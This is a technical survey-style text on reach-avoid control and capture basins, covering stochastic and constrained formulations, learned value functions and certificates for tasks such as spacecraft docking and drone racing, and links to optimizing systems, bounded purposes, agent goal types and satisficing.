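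Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, extend the theory to continuous motion with random disturbances. The state follows dX = f(X, u) dt + σ(X, u) dW, where W is *Brownian motion*, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They stop each run when it reaches the target, when it enters the states to avoid, or when time runs out. The run scores 1 if it stops in the target and 0 otherwise, and V is the highest expected score.

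Between the target and the states to avoid, V satisfies

∂V/∂t + max over u of [ f · ∇V + ½ Tr(σσᵀ ∇²V) ] = 0

The term with f is the change in V due to steering and drift, as in the cart's equation. The other term depends on the curvature of V and is the change due to noise, which spreads the state over nearby positions. V is 1 on the target, 0 on the states to avoid, and 0 at the deadline everywhere outside the target.

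The score jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the target, which standard numerical methods handle badly. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore use a slightly smaller target and let the score rise continuously from 0 at the old edge to 1 at the new one. The resulting value never exceeds the true V and converges to it as the gap between the two edges shrinks.

The conference paper *On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization* gives the example of a swimmer who must reach an island in a river before going over a waterfall. The current flows towards the waterfall at 1 − ay² m/s, where y is the distance from the middle of the river, with random motion added. The swimmer's speed is 0.6 m/s. If the current is uniform (a = 0), a swimmer who starts downstream of the island has little chance of reaching it. If a = 0.04, the current is slower than 0.6 m/s at distances of more than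 about 3.2 m from the middle, so the swimmer can move upstream there, pass the island and then swim down to it.

The theory assumes noise in every direction, so a swimmer just above the waterfall has a tiny chance of reaching the island, and one close to the island could still go over the falls. The reach-avoid set would therefore include almost the whole river at p = 0 and little more than the island at p = 1. The threshold has to lie between these extremes to separate good starts from bad ones.

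### Maximizing success and limiting failure

If the robot stays on the charger for ever, it doesn't reach cell 4, but its battery doesn't run flat. When we maximize the probability of success, we treat this outcome the same as a flat battery. An owner who has to retrieve stranded robots would rather the robot stayed on the charger than ran its battery flat, and might want to maximize the probability of reaching cell 4 while keeping the probability of a flat battery below some bound.

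Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* that this second task can require a non-stationary policy. A *stationary* policy chooses each move, possibly at random, from the present state alone. Such a policy is enough to maximize the robot's probability of success when there is no deadline, but it may not be enough when there is a bound on failure.

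Suppose B = 5 and the probability that the battery runs flat must be at most 0.1. The policy that maximizes success fails with probability 0.271, which exceeds this limit. Making the robot less likely to leave the charger at each step doesn't help. Even if that probability is only 0.01, the robot eventually leaves, and it keeps trying until it either arrives or runs flat. Any stationary policy with a chance of success therefore fails with probability at least 0.271, so the only stationary policies within the limit never reach cell 4.

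The robot can solve the problem with a single lottery at the start. With probability 0.369, it follows the best policy until it succeeds or fails, and otherwise it stays on the charger forever. It then fails with probability 0.369 × 0.271 = 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.369 × 0.729 = 0.269. But the robot must remember the result, because it cannot be inferred from its position and charge.

Omidi and colleagues use a three-state example to show how large the difference can be. From the start, one action leads to the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β) and to failure with probability 0.1β, and otherwise changes nothing. The other action is to wait. Any stationary policy that tries the first action eventually fails with probability β. If β = 0.01 and the probability of failure may not exceed 0.0099, a stationary policy must wait forever and so never reaches the goal. A lottery at the start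 that chooses to keep trying with probability 0.99, and otherwise to wait forever, meets the bound and succeeds with probability 0.9801. As β approaches 0, the difference in the probability of success approaches 1.

A time-dependent policy can copy the lottery without remembering its outcome. If the system is still at the start after many steps, it has probably been waiting all along, so the policy tries less and less often. In the example, it tries with probability 0.99 at first and with probability below one half after 44 steps. The attempts become rare enough that the policy may never succeed or fail, which keeps it within the bound.

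### How the optimal policy switches

Omidi and colleagues find the best policy in the general case by treating the goal and failure states as ones the system cannot leave. The long-run share of time in the goal then equals the probability of reaching it. The task becomes a linear program with two sets of variables, one for how often the system uses each action in the long run and one for how it gets to those long-run states. The optimal policy starts with one stationary rule and switches to another at a random moment, so it needs only one bit of memory to record whether it has switched.

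The test case for the method is a ship that must reach a port in a strong, gusty wind without hitting an island or the banks. The ship can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water. The table shows the outcomes under the optimal policy for each of three bounds on failure.

| Highest permitted probability of failure | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
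| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

In the last row the bound has no effect, so 0.669 is also the answer to the first task, plain maximization. Reducing the risk of a collision from 33% to 5% eliminates almost nine tenths of the ship's successful trips. In general, neither task is a safer version of the other. The owner has to decide how much worse a collision is than a ship at anchor.

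Memory helps much less for the ship than in the three-state example. When the permitted probability of failure is about 0.068, the switching policy reaches the port with probability 0.160, compared with 0.138 for a stationary policy built from the same solution. This is the largest relative gain among the 12 bounds tested, and at some bounds there is no gain. Other stationary policies might do better than the one in the comparison, so the benefit of memory may be even smaller. The switching policy is optimal for a grid model with wind effects estimated from 100 random samples per state and action, and Omidi and colleagues note that its guarantees do not automatically apply to the original continuous system.

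### Meeting a threshold at the lowest cost

If a success probability of 0.9 is good enough, a designer may prefer saving energy to raising the probability further. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the states by whether any policy starting there can succeed with probability at least p. If one can, the controller should minimize the expected cost while keeping the probability at p or above. Otherwise, it should make success as likely as possible.

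The threshold applies at every state in the first group, which is stricter than applying it only at the start. Suppose B = 6 and p = 0.9, and the robot is in cell 1 with four units left after using two on its first move. Carrying on would take three more steps, and turning back would take at least six. If the threshold applied only at the start on the charger, the robot could carry on, because never turning back succeeds from the start with probability 0.9477. But from cell 1 with four units, carrying on succeeds with probability only 0.729, while turning back succeeds with probability 0.972. Under the formulation of Pan and colleagues, the robot must therefore turn back.

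Their program learns by trial and error, without a model of the system. It uses a recursion like the one for the cart, with an average over the possible next states and a discount factor γ. Pan and colleagues prove that the result gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which they call a *reach-avoid probability certificate*.

The bound can be very loose for long tasks, because a success after T steps counts only as γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, always after 200 steps, would get a bound of only about 0.12. The program corrects for this by dividing the bound by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The result is a more realistic estimate but no longer a guaranteed lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the trained controller meets the threshold.

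Pan and colleagues tested the program in simulation with p = 0.5. In two deterministic tasks, it reached the goal in 78% and 89% of runs, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO, an earlier minimum-cost method for deterministic systems, after the same amount of training. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions, their recursion had a success rate of 94%, compared with 32% for a simpler recursion that gives no signal until the system reaches the target.

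They then varied p for the hopping robot. With p = 0, the robot hardly moved, which kept the cost low, but it rarely reached the goal. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose steeply while the success rate barely improved. The program often exceeds its threshold because its updates push towards both a lower cost and a higher probability of success. In practice, p therefore serves more to adjust the balance between cost and success than to set an exact probability.

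### Learning the probability and checking it against the equation

A program that learns only from simulated runs may find a good policy but estimate its probability of success poorly. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, combine simulated runs with the differential equation for V. They first add the remaining time to the state and freeze each run once it reaches the target or a state to avoid. A run earns a reward of 1 if it is in the target when time runs out. The expected total reward then equals the reach-avoid probability, so standard learning programs can maximize it.

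Training begins with simulated runs. The program then gradually gives more weight to how well its estimate of V satisfies the differential equation and matches the known values at the edges. The order matters because any constant function satisfies the equation between the edges, and the information about success comes only from the edges. With the right edge values, the equation has a unique solution, but a program that reduces its errors step by step may not find it.

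Hoshino and Nakahira show this with a point that can move along a line at a speed of up to 1, with random motion added, and has two seconds to reach position 2. The best policy is to move right at full speed, which succeeds with probability 0.63 from position 0. When they trained a program on the equation alone, it failed in six of ten training runs, although its errors in the equation were no larger in those runs than in the successful ones. The combined method found a nearly optimal policy in all ten. Learning from simulated runs alone also found the policy every time, but estimated the probabilities less accurately.

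Their harder test is a simulated car that must enter a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The state has eight dimensions, including the remaining time, which is too many for an ordinary grid. They compared the learned probabilities with success rates in repeated simulations. The mean squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method, against 0.0636 for the better of two programs trained on simulated runs alone. The combined method was less accurate near states the earlier programs had often visited, but more accurate further away.

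An average squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 in the probability. A start with an estimated probability of 0.9 could easily have a true probability below 0.7. The estimate shows where recovery is likely, but it is too rough to certify that a start meets a high threshold.

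## Spacecraft docking: learning reach-avoid sets too large to tabulate

A spacecraft that docks with another must control its position, speed, orientation and rotation at once. Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues compute a reach-avoid set for this task in *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, from May 2026. The target spacecraft is in a circular orbit at 400 km and does not tumble. The approaching spacecraft, the chaser, can apply up to 20 newtons of force along each of its axes and up to 1.5 newton-metres of torque about each.

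The state consists of 13 numbers. Three give the chaser's position relative to the target, three its velocity, four its orientation and three its rate of rotation. The chaser must not hit the target's body. To dock, it must meet all the following conditions at the same moment.

| Quantity | Permitted at docking |
|---|---|
| Sideways distance from the port | less than 10 cm |
| Sideways speed | less than 2 cm/s |
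| Approach speed | 3 to 10 cm/s |
| Error in orientation | at most 8.7° |
| Rate of rotation | at most 0.15 to 0.4°/s, depending on the axis |

Because of the minimum approach speed, the chaser can only pass through the target set, as the boat does at its dock. The port is part of the body the chaser must not hit, so every successful path ends close to a collision.

### A table with 10²⁶ entries

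With 100 grid points per dimension, a table of the value function would have 100¹³ = 10²⁶ entries. A computer that updated a trillion entries a second would need about three million years for one pass through the table. Ten points per dimension would reduce the table to ten trillion entries, but in a region 10 m across the points would be about a metre apart, which is too coarse to resolve the 20 cm docking window.

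Some problems can be split into smaller ones. In a planar version of the task with six state variables, turning does not affect the chaser's path, so Thorup and colleagues compute values on one grid for position and velocity and on another for rotation, then take the larger of the two. The split works because a chaser that lines up early can hold its orientation until its position is right. In the full problem, the thrusters turn with the chaser, so the direction of thrust depends on its orientation and the problem can no longer be split this way.

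### Training on the equation and on examples

A neural network replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, here about half a million. The estimate of the value function is

V(x, t) = max{ l(x), g(x) } + (T − t) N(x, t)

where N is the network's output and the deadline T is 10 seconds. At the deadline the second term vanishes, so V is exactly right there whatever the parameters are. This helps because the docking window is so small that randomly chosen training points would hardly ever fall inside it.

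For earlier times, training uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation from the cart example. It picks random states and times, measures how far V is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the parameters to reduce this error. This method, known as DeepReach, works poorly on the docking problem. The minimum and maximum in the equation leave large regions where the error gives little information about how to improve V. Errors also accumulate, because the values at early times depend on those closer to the deadline.

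Thorup and colleagues therefore add examples from a *predictive controller*, a program that simulates many variations of a control sequence and keeps the best. They use the best path's score as an example of V. No path can score below V, so an accurately simulated example may make a good starting state look bad, but it can't make a bad one look good. Training also adds a penalty whenever the network labels a state as a success but the example's score indicates a failure.

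Training begins near the deadline and works back in stages. At each checkpoint, the network is tested on examples it has not trained on, and training moves on only when the errors are small enough. The predictive controller then produces new examples, starting its search from the network's current policy, so a better network leads to better examples. The whole process took 28 hours on a workstation with two graphics cards, including 46 minutes for each simulation of 200,000 paths over the full ten seconds.

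### How well the chaser docks

The controller uses the slope of V to decide which way to thrust. If the chaser starts outside the ten-second basin, the controller steers it towards the basin, and a separately trained safety filter overrides the controller when there is a risk of collision. Once the chaser is inside, the controller repeatedly finds the shortest time in which the chaser can still dock and steers accordingly.

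In 10,000 simulated runs of up to 120 seconds from random starting states, the chaser docked in 98.88% of runs, collided with the target in 0.58% and ran out of time in 0.54%. Thorup and colleagues also compared five controllers, all with the safety filter, from the same 500 starting states.

| Controller | Docked | Collided | Ran out of time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with examples | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16 ms |
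| Predictive controller that uses the same network | 83.0% | 1.4% | 15.6% | 12.7 s |
| Predictive controller alone | 0% | 27.0% | 73.0% | 19.6 s |
| DeepReach without examples | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 6 ms |
| Reinforcement learning (Hsu and colleagues) | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.4 ms |

Both predictive controllers are far too slow for use in flight, because a decision can take 12.7 seconds and the chaser could dock in ten.

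These rates are for a controller with a safety filter, starting both inside and outside the basin, so they do not measure the computed basin's accuracy. The planar version allows a direct test against the grids, and this comparison used 500,000 states.

| Method | Share of the true basin it includes | Share of other states it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with examples | 81.1% | 0.15% |
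| DeepReach without examples | 10.8% | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 58.5% |

Some of the disagreements may be errors in the grid, which is inaccurate around the sharp corners of the port. The model also omits disturbances, and Thorup and colleagues leave formal verification to future work.

### Learning by trial and error

The reinforcement-learning method in these tables comes from Hsu and colleagues, who adapted reach-avoid problems to programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs normally maximize a sum of rewards. If they are rewarded for arrivals and penalized for collisions, the result depends on the size of the penalty, whereas the reach-avoid score has no penalty to tune. In a test with a moving point, the sum of rewards worked reasonably well when the penalty for a collision equaled the reward for an arrival, but poorly when the penalty was a tenth as large.

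As the cart example showed, discounting makes the recursion settle on one answer. If two guesses for V differ by at most D at any state, an undiscounted update never increases that difference, because it only takes maximums and minimums. But it need not reduce the difference either, so the guesses may stay D apart forever. Discounting multiplies the part of the update that depends on the guess by γ, so the difference falls to at most γD after one update and γ²D after two. Convergence is slow if γ is close to 1. Reducing an error by a factor of 100 takes about 460 updates with γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 with γ = 0.9999, the value in one of Hsu and colleagues' experiments.

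The same formula makes the discounted set conservative, because it mixes in max{l, g}, the score for stopping now, which is never lower than the score for the better of stopping and continuing. If both recursions start from the same values, the discounted values are therefore at least as high in every round and in the limit. So any state with a discounted value of 0 or less also has a true value of 0 or less.

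This proof applies to the exact solution, but a neural network only approximates that solution and can err in either direction. Hsu and colleagues checked the network's labels by running its own policy from the same states. A false success is a state that the network labels a success but from which its policy fails. The false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three state variables, and 20% for a lunar lander with six.

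Simulating the policy and using the outcome in place of the network's estimate gives better labels. An accurately simulated success proves that a start is in the capture basin, but a simulated failure doesn't prove that it is outside, because another policy might succeed. For the two cars, using simulated outcomes removed all false successes and left false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

If there is an opponent, one simulated success doesn't prove that a start is in the reach-avoid set, because the opponent may do better than the simulation assumes. Hsu and colleagues studied a game in which an attacking car tries to reach a target and a defending car tries to catch it. They took starts from which the attacker won in simulation, then tried tens of thousands of move sequences for the defender. The attacker failed from about a third of these starts.

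### A discount that keeps the set exact

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, apply the discount differently. They multiply the values of l and g after t steps by γᵗ. With the signs used here and without disturbances, the recursion becomes

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), γ × best V among the successors of x } }

This recursion also has only one solution. Multiplying a score by a positive number does not change its sign, so the states with V < 0 are exactly those from which the system can succeed, whatever the value of γ. For the cart at (5, 3) with γ = 0.9, Hsu and colleagues' version gives 0.17, wrongly marking the state as a failure, while the new version gives −0.36, a success. A cart that stays parked outside the target forever scores 0, which does not count as a success because success requires V < 0.

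The choice of γ still matters in practice. With γ = 0.9, a success after 60 steps counts for only 0.2% of its undiscounted score, so a tiny error in the network can make it count as a failure. But if γ is small enough for the dynamics, V has no sudden jumps, which Li and colleagues found seems to speed up learning. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar condition for continuous time. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also finds a discount that leaves the computed set unchanged, for problems with only a target or only states to avoid. It lists reach-avoid problems as future work.

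### From an estimate to a proved set

The trained network may not be exact even though the recursion is, so Li and colleagues add a separate proof. They simulate the learned policy from a state x without disturbances, record the controls, and bound how far any path that starts near x and uses the same controls could stray from the simulated one. If one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most L, an initial distance ε grows to at most Lᵗε after t steps, plus the effect of disturbances. If the simulated path stays within the limits and enters the target by a wide enough margin, every start within ε of x is in the basin.

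The bound works best for short tasks. With L = 1.1, a distance can grow about fourfold in 15 steps, but more than a hundredfold in 50. Li and colleagues also have a slower method with tighter bounds, which they applied to a 12-variable model of a race between two small drones. One drone has to overtake the other before a gate and avoid the air pushed down by the other's propellers. All simulated runs from the certified set succeeded. So did real flights from 50 certified starts, after the researchers excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries or tracking failures. The proof covers uncertainty in the other drone's acceleration, but not those failures.

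Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the same race but estimate the growth in distance from 158 random pairs of nearby starts. This makes the certified set less cautious, but the guarantee becomes statistical. With 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of pairs drawn the same way would lead to a false certificate. The 10% is a share of all pairs, including those that receive no certificate, so if only a fifth of pairs received one, up to half of the certificates could be false. Lowering the 10% to 1% would take ten times as many samples. Smith and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to randomly drawn states, not the states the drone meets during a race. They use it to decide when to trust the learned policy and when to switch to a fallback controller.

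A third approach is to bound the network's error directly. In Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, a solver searches the whole region for a point where the network violates the condition at the deadline by more than ε₁ or the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by more than ε₂. If it finds one, training continues around that point. If it proves that there are none, the network's value at time t differs from the true V by at most

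ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

States where the network's value is at most −ε are then certain to be in the true set, and states where it exceeds ε are certain to be outside it. This gives an inner and an outer set, like the boxes around the boat's basin. The case study has only two state variables and no obstacles.

### A function that falls on the way to the target

We can also prove that a given controller succeeds without knowing the value function. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, look for a function W, a *certificate*, and numbers α > β and δ > 0 such that

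- W is at most β at every starting state;
- W is at least α at every state to avoid;
- from every state outside the target where W is at most β, the next step lowers W by at least δ.

If a system starts with W at or below β, W only falls until the system reaches the target, so W stays below α and the system never enters a state to avoid. If W also has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by δ forever, so the system must reach the target. All states with W ≤ β are therefore in the capture basin. W plays the same role as the robot's countdown, and checking it involves only single steps. The proof gives little information about the arrival time. With the δ = 10⁻⁷ that Mandal and colleagues use, W could take ten million steps to fall by one unit.

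They apply this to a docking task with motion in two dimensions, four state variables, and a speed limit that tightens near the target. The controller and the certificate are both small neural networks. A verifier program either proves that the conditions hold everywhere or finds a counterexample, and training then continues near it. With runs limited to 12 hours, the basic method succeeded only once, for the smallest starting region. Fixing W by hand on the target and on the states to avoid extended the proof to starting positions up to 3 m away along each axis.

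To cover more distant starting positions, Mandal and colleagues chained controllers together. Each new controller only has to reach the set that the previous certificate covers, just as each phase of the backflip only has to end inside the next basin. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 m away along each axis and took a little under six hours.

The two networks together have fewer than 2,000 parameters, while the network for the 13-variable problem has about 300 times as many. Mandal and colleagues tried a larger controller that docked safely in all of 4,000 simulated trials, but this does not prove that it always will. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that certificates gave a formal guarantee for the planar docking task but reachability analysis did not. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected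 Systems* (2026), Zhou, Wu and Yang handle large groups of vehicles by reusing certificates between groups with the same structure.

### Certificates for random disturbances

If disturbances are random, W may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, call such a function a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. To prove that the probability of success is at least p, W must never be negative and must satisfy three conditions:

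- W is at most 1 at every starting state;
- W is at least 1/(1 − p) at every state to avoid;
- from every state outside the target where W is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of W after one step is lower by at least some fixed δ > 0.

For p = 0.9, W must rise from 1 to 10 before the system can fail. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays only games that are unfavourable on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding 10 euros. Otherwise the gambler's average holding would exceed the initial euro. In the same way, W reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1. In all other runs the system reaches the target, because W cannot keep falling by δ on average and stay above zero.

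For the robot with uncertain energy use, we can build W from the probability of failure plus a tiny multiple of the expected number of remaining steps, scaled so that W = 1 at the start. With B = 5, we can then prove a success probability as close as we like to the true value of 0.729.

Žikelić and colleagues train W and the controller together and check the conditions on a grid. To cover the states between grid points, they require W to fall by an extra margin at each point. This margin depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the networks and the dynamics can change. The check therefore still needs a grid, which the network was supposed to replace. They compare their method with an older one that proves the system reaches the target before considering the limits.

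| Task | Proved probability, target and limits together | Proved probability, target first |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

When they started with poorly trained controllers and kept them fixed, they found no proof for any of the three tasks. Letting the controller change as well gave proofs for two of them.

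*VeRecycle* (2025) still describes this cycle of training and checking as the state of the art. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates and controllers together for systems that move continuously under random noise. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can supply the certificate. If a policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in the target, with later rewards discounted by γ, its expected total reward rises on average as the system approaches the target. Subtracting this total from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average. The result requires a policy that succeeds with probability 1, and the experiments use only small finite grids.

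### The cost of a wrong label

A false "captured" label leads the chaser to start an approach it cannot complete, which may end in a collision. A false "lost" label makes it give up an approach that would have worked, which wastes time and fuel. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an abandoned approach, the chaser should attempt the approach only if its chance of a collision is below one in 1,000.

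When the basin is small, even a low error rate can make many "captured" labels wrong. Suppose only 1% of 100,000 states are in the basin. At the error rates from the planar docking test, the network trained with examples would correctly label 811 states as captured and mislabel about 149 others as captured, so about 15% of its "captured" labels would be wrong. For the reinforcement-learning baseline, 98% would be wrong.

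A designer can reduce false "captured" labels by requiring V to be below some negative number instead of 0, but this produces more false "lost" labels. With a proved error bound like Solanki and colleagues' ε, requiring V ≤ −ε eliminates false "captured" labels.

In the docking simulations, wrongly labelling a state "lost" does little harm because the controller keeps steering towards the basin. An airliner without engine power can't try a second approach, so wrongly ruling out the only runway within reach could be as bad as a crash.

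## Optimizing systems and bounded purposes: what capture basins add

In every case so far, someone chose the target and the limits in advance, and we asked which states the system could succeed from. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint starts from the system instead and asks what makes a physical process an optimizing one. Flint's answer is that the system has a basin of attraction, from which it tends towards a goal despite disturbances. This definition doesn't include limits along the way or a point at which the task is finished.

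### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing, and requires no mind or intention.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way. A tree also qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite does not qualify because a push leaves it in a new orbit, and it does not tend to return to the old one.

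Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A barrier across the valley stops the ball. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system is more robust. But it is fragile in new ways, because changing a few bits in the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill.

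Flint notes that an optimizing system is very close to a dynamical system with attractors, and uses his definition to resolve a difficult case from Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small set of positions, so some definitions of optimization would absurdly count it as an optimizer. Flint's definition does not, because the water only stays where it is, and a spilled drop has no tendency to go back into the bottle.

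### A building site with limits

One of Flint's main examples is a group of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. If someone comes in at night and removes some walls, the builders replace them. The target is the set of configurations with a finished house, and the basin of attraction contains the possible arrangements of healthy builders and usable materials.

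Suppose the house in the example needs 100 panels and the builders can put up at most five a day. They start with 120 panels in store and food for 30 days. The state consists of the number of panels in place, the number in store and the days of food left. The control is the number of panels the builders put up each day. K contains the states in which the food has not run short, and C contains the states in K with all 100 panels in place.

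A state is in the capture basin if the store holds enough panels to finish the house and a day's food for every five panels still to be installed. At the start, the job takes 20 days, which leaves 20 panels and ten days' food to spare. If a fire then destroys 30 panels, too few remain to finish the house, so the new state is outside the basin even though the builders are healthy and most of the materials are intact. "Healthy builders and usable materials" therefore only roughly describes the states from which success is possible.

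Even if the builders finish on time, they eventually run out of food, so the viability kernel of K is empty. Flint acknowledges a more general version of this problem. Every power source in a sealed chamber eventually runs out, so strictly speaking no system tends towards its target for ever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the tendency to last only until some time T. A capture basin needs neither change, because it requires only that the builders finish before the food runs out.

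The comparison with attractors is Flint's own. The version with K and C is an inference from the example, not something that Flint proposes.

### Three features of a bounded purpose

We call a purpose *bounded* if reaching its target is enough, it has limits to stay within along the way, and it ends either on arrival or at a deadline. Finishing the house before the food runs out is bounded. In another of Flint's examples, a person works to make money, and the target is a high bank balance. Flint remarks that this target has no upper bound, so no balance is ever enough.

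This definition is new, but it resembles the one in *Task goal*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, which defines a task as a goal for which an AI can do everything worth doing within limited space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task. A less obvious failure occurs in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

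The table shows which features each kind of basin expresses.

| Set | What counts as enough | Limits on the way | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | coming ever closer to the attractor | none | none |
| Viability kernel | nothing, since there is no target | K | none |
| Capture basin | reaching C | K | arrival, or a deadline if the state includes a clock |

The differences are not absolute, because a basin of attraction is also a capture basin if we widen its target suitably and fix the rule for the controls, as in the polluted lake example. But a purpose can have all three features without any attractor, as with the boat that passes its dock and cannot stop there.

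### Achieving, maintaining and giving up

Programmers who build software agents have long distinguished goals in a similar way. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) describes *achievement goals*, which are to bring about some state of affairs, and *maintenance goals*, which are to preserve one. It writes these in temporal logic as ◇φ ("eventually φ") and □φ ("always φ"). It also mentions goals of the form φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"), like the robot's task in the corridor.

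*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) adds combinations such as "achieve, then maintain". For example, after a software assistant books a meeting, it should keep monitoring the arrangements until the meeting takes place, and find a new time whenever a key participant drops out.

None of these papers uses capture basins, but translating them into those terms is simple. In the table, X again contains all states, and D is a second target inside K.

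| Goal | Formula | States from which it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve C | ◇C | Capt(X, C) |
| Maintain K | □K | Viab(K) |
| Maintain K until C | K U C | Capt(K, C) |
| Achieve C, then maintain K until D | ◇(C ∧ (K U D)) | Capt(X, C ∩ Capt(K, D)) |

A bounded purpose needs both a target and limits, but an achievement goal has only a target and a maintenance goal has only limits. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave this combination, maintaining ψ while achieving φ, to future work and suggest the formula ◇φ ∧ ((□ψ) U φ). Read literally, this formula is too strong. Unless φ is true at the start, □ψ must be true at the first step, so ψ must hold forever, even after the agent has achieved φ. In the corridor example with B = 5, the robot can satisfy this formula only from the five states where it is already in cell 4, but it can satisfy "K until C" from 21 states. The simpler ψ U φ is enough,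 since in the standard semantics it already requires φ to become true eventually.

An agent can also satisfy the same formula without working towards the target. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, give the example of an assistant that must not book travel until someone approves the budget. If the assistant has no control over the approval, it can only wait. Dastani and colleagues implement such goals by having the agent maintain the condition and assume that the "until" event will come, whereas a reach-avoid controller has to bring the event about.

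Achievement goals also need a rule for stopping. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an intention as a persistent goal, which an agent pursues until it has achieved the goal, knows the goal is impossible or no longer has a reason for it. In the framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an achievement goal therefore has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal when it believes either condition is true. If a plan ends and neither condition is true, the agent makes another plan.

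The programmer has to choose the failure condition, and a capture basin can supply one. The goal "K until C" becomes impossible at exactly the moment the state leaves Capt(K, C). After the fire, the builders have 90 panels and could carry on for 18 days before the store was empty. With the basin as their failure condition, they would know on the first morning that they could not finish. They would still need to know how many panels had burned, because the framework checks its conditions against what the agent believes.

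Neither K nor C represents the third reason for dropping a goal, so the capture basin stays the same if the buyer cancels the order for the house.

### Enough, but not the most

The idea that some outcomes are good enough comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that real organisms lack the information and computing power to find the best option. According to *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), Simon proposed that they instead set an aspiration level kᵢ for each criterion and look for an option whose value vᵢ on every criterion is at least kᵢ. Simon called this *satisficing*. The acceptable options form a set, like the states in C, and none of them has to be the best.

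*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that reaching the acceptable range changes how an agent behaves, so satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing. It studies a simple learning rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions. The rule values each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to the aspiration level.

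Suppose one action yields an average reward of 0.6 and another 0.5, and the agent has chosen the first in 80% of trials. With an aspiration level of 0.4, their values are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent stays with the first action, and each further trial strengthens its lead. With an aspiration level of 0.9, both actions fall short, and the values are 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24 and 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The agent now prefers the second action because it has tried that action less. The two values balance when the first action has about 57% of the trials, so the agent keeps switching indefinitely and chooses the worse action 43% of the time. The paper likewise finds that exploration does not settle when the level is too high.

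A target makes a purpose bounded in practice only if the system can reach it. A capture basin tests whether the system can do so while staying within limits on the way. Simon's levels do not express these limits, because they apply to the option the agent ends up with, not to the states it passes through. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel point out in *Satisficing* that satisficing still lacks a standard formalization, so there is no agreed version to compare with a capture basin.

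### Agents with aspirations

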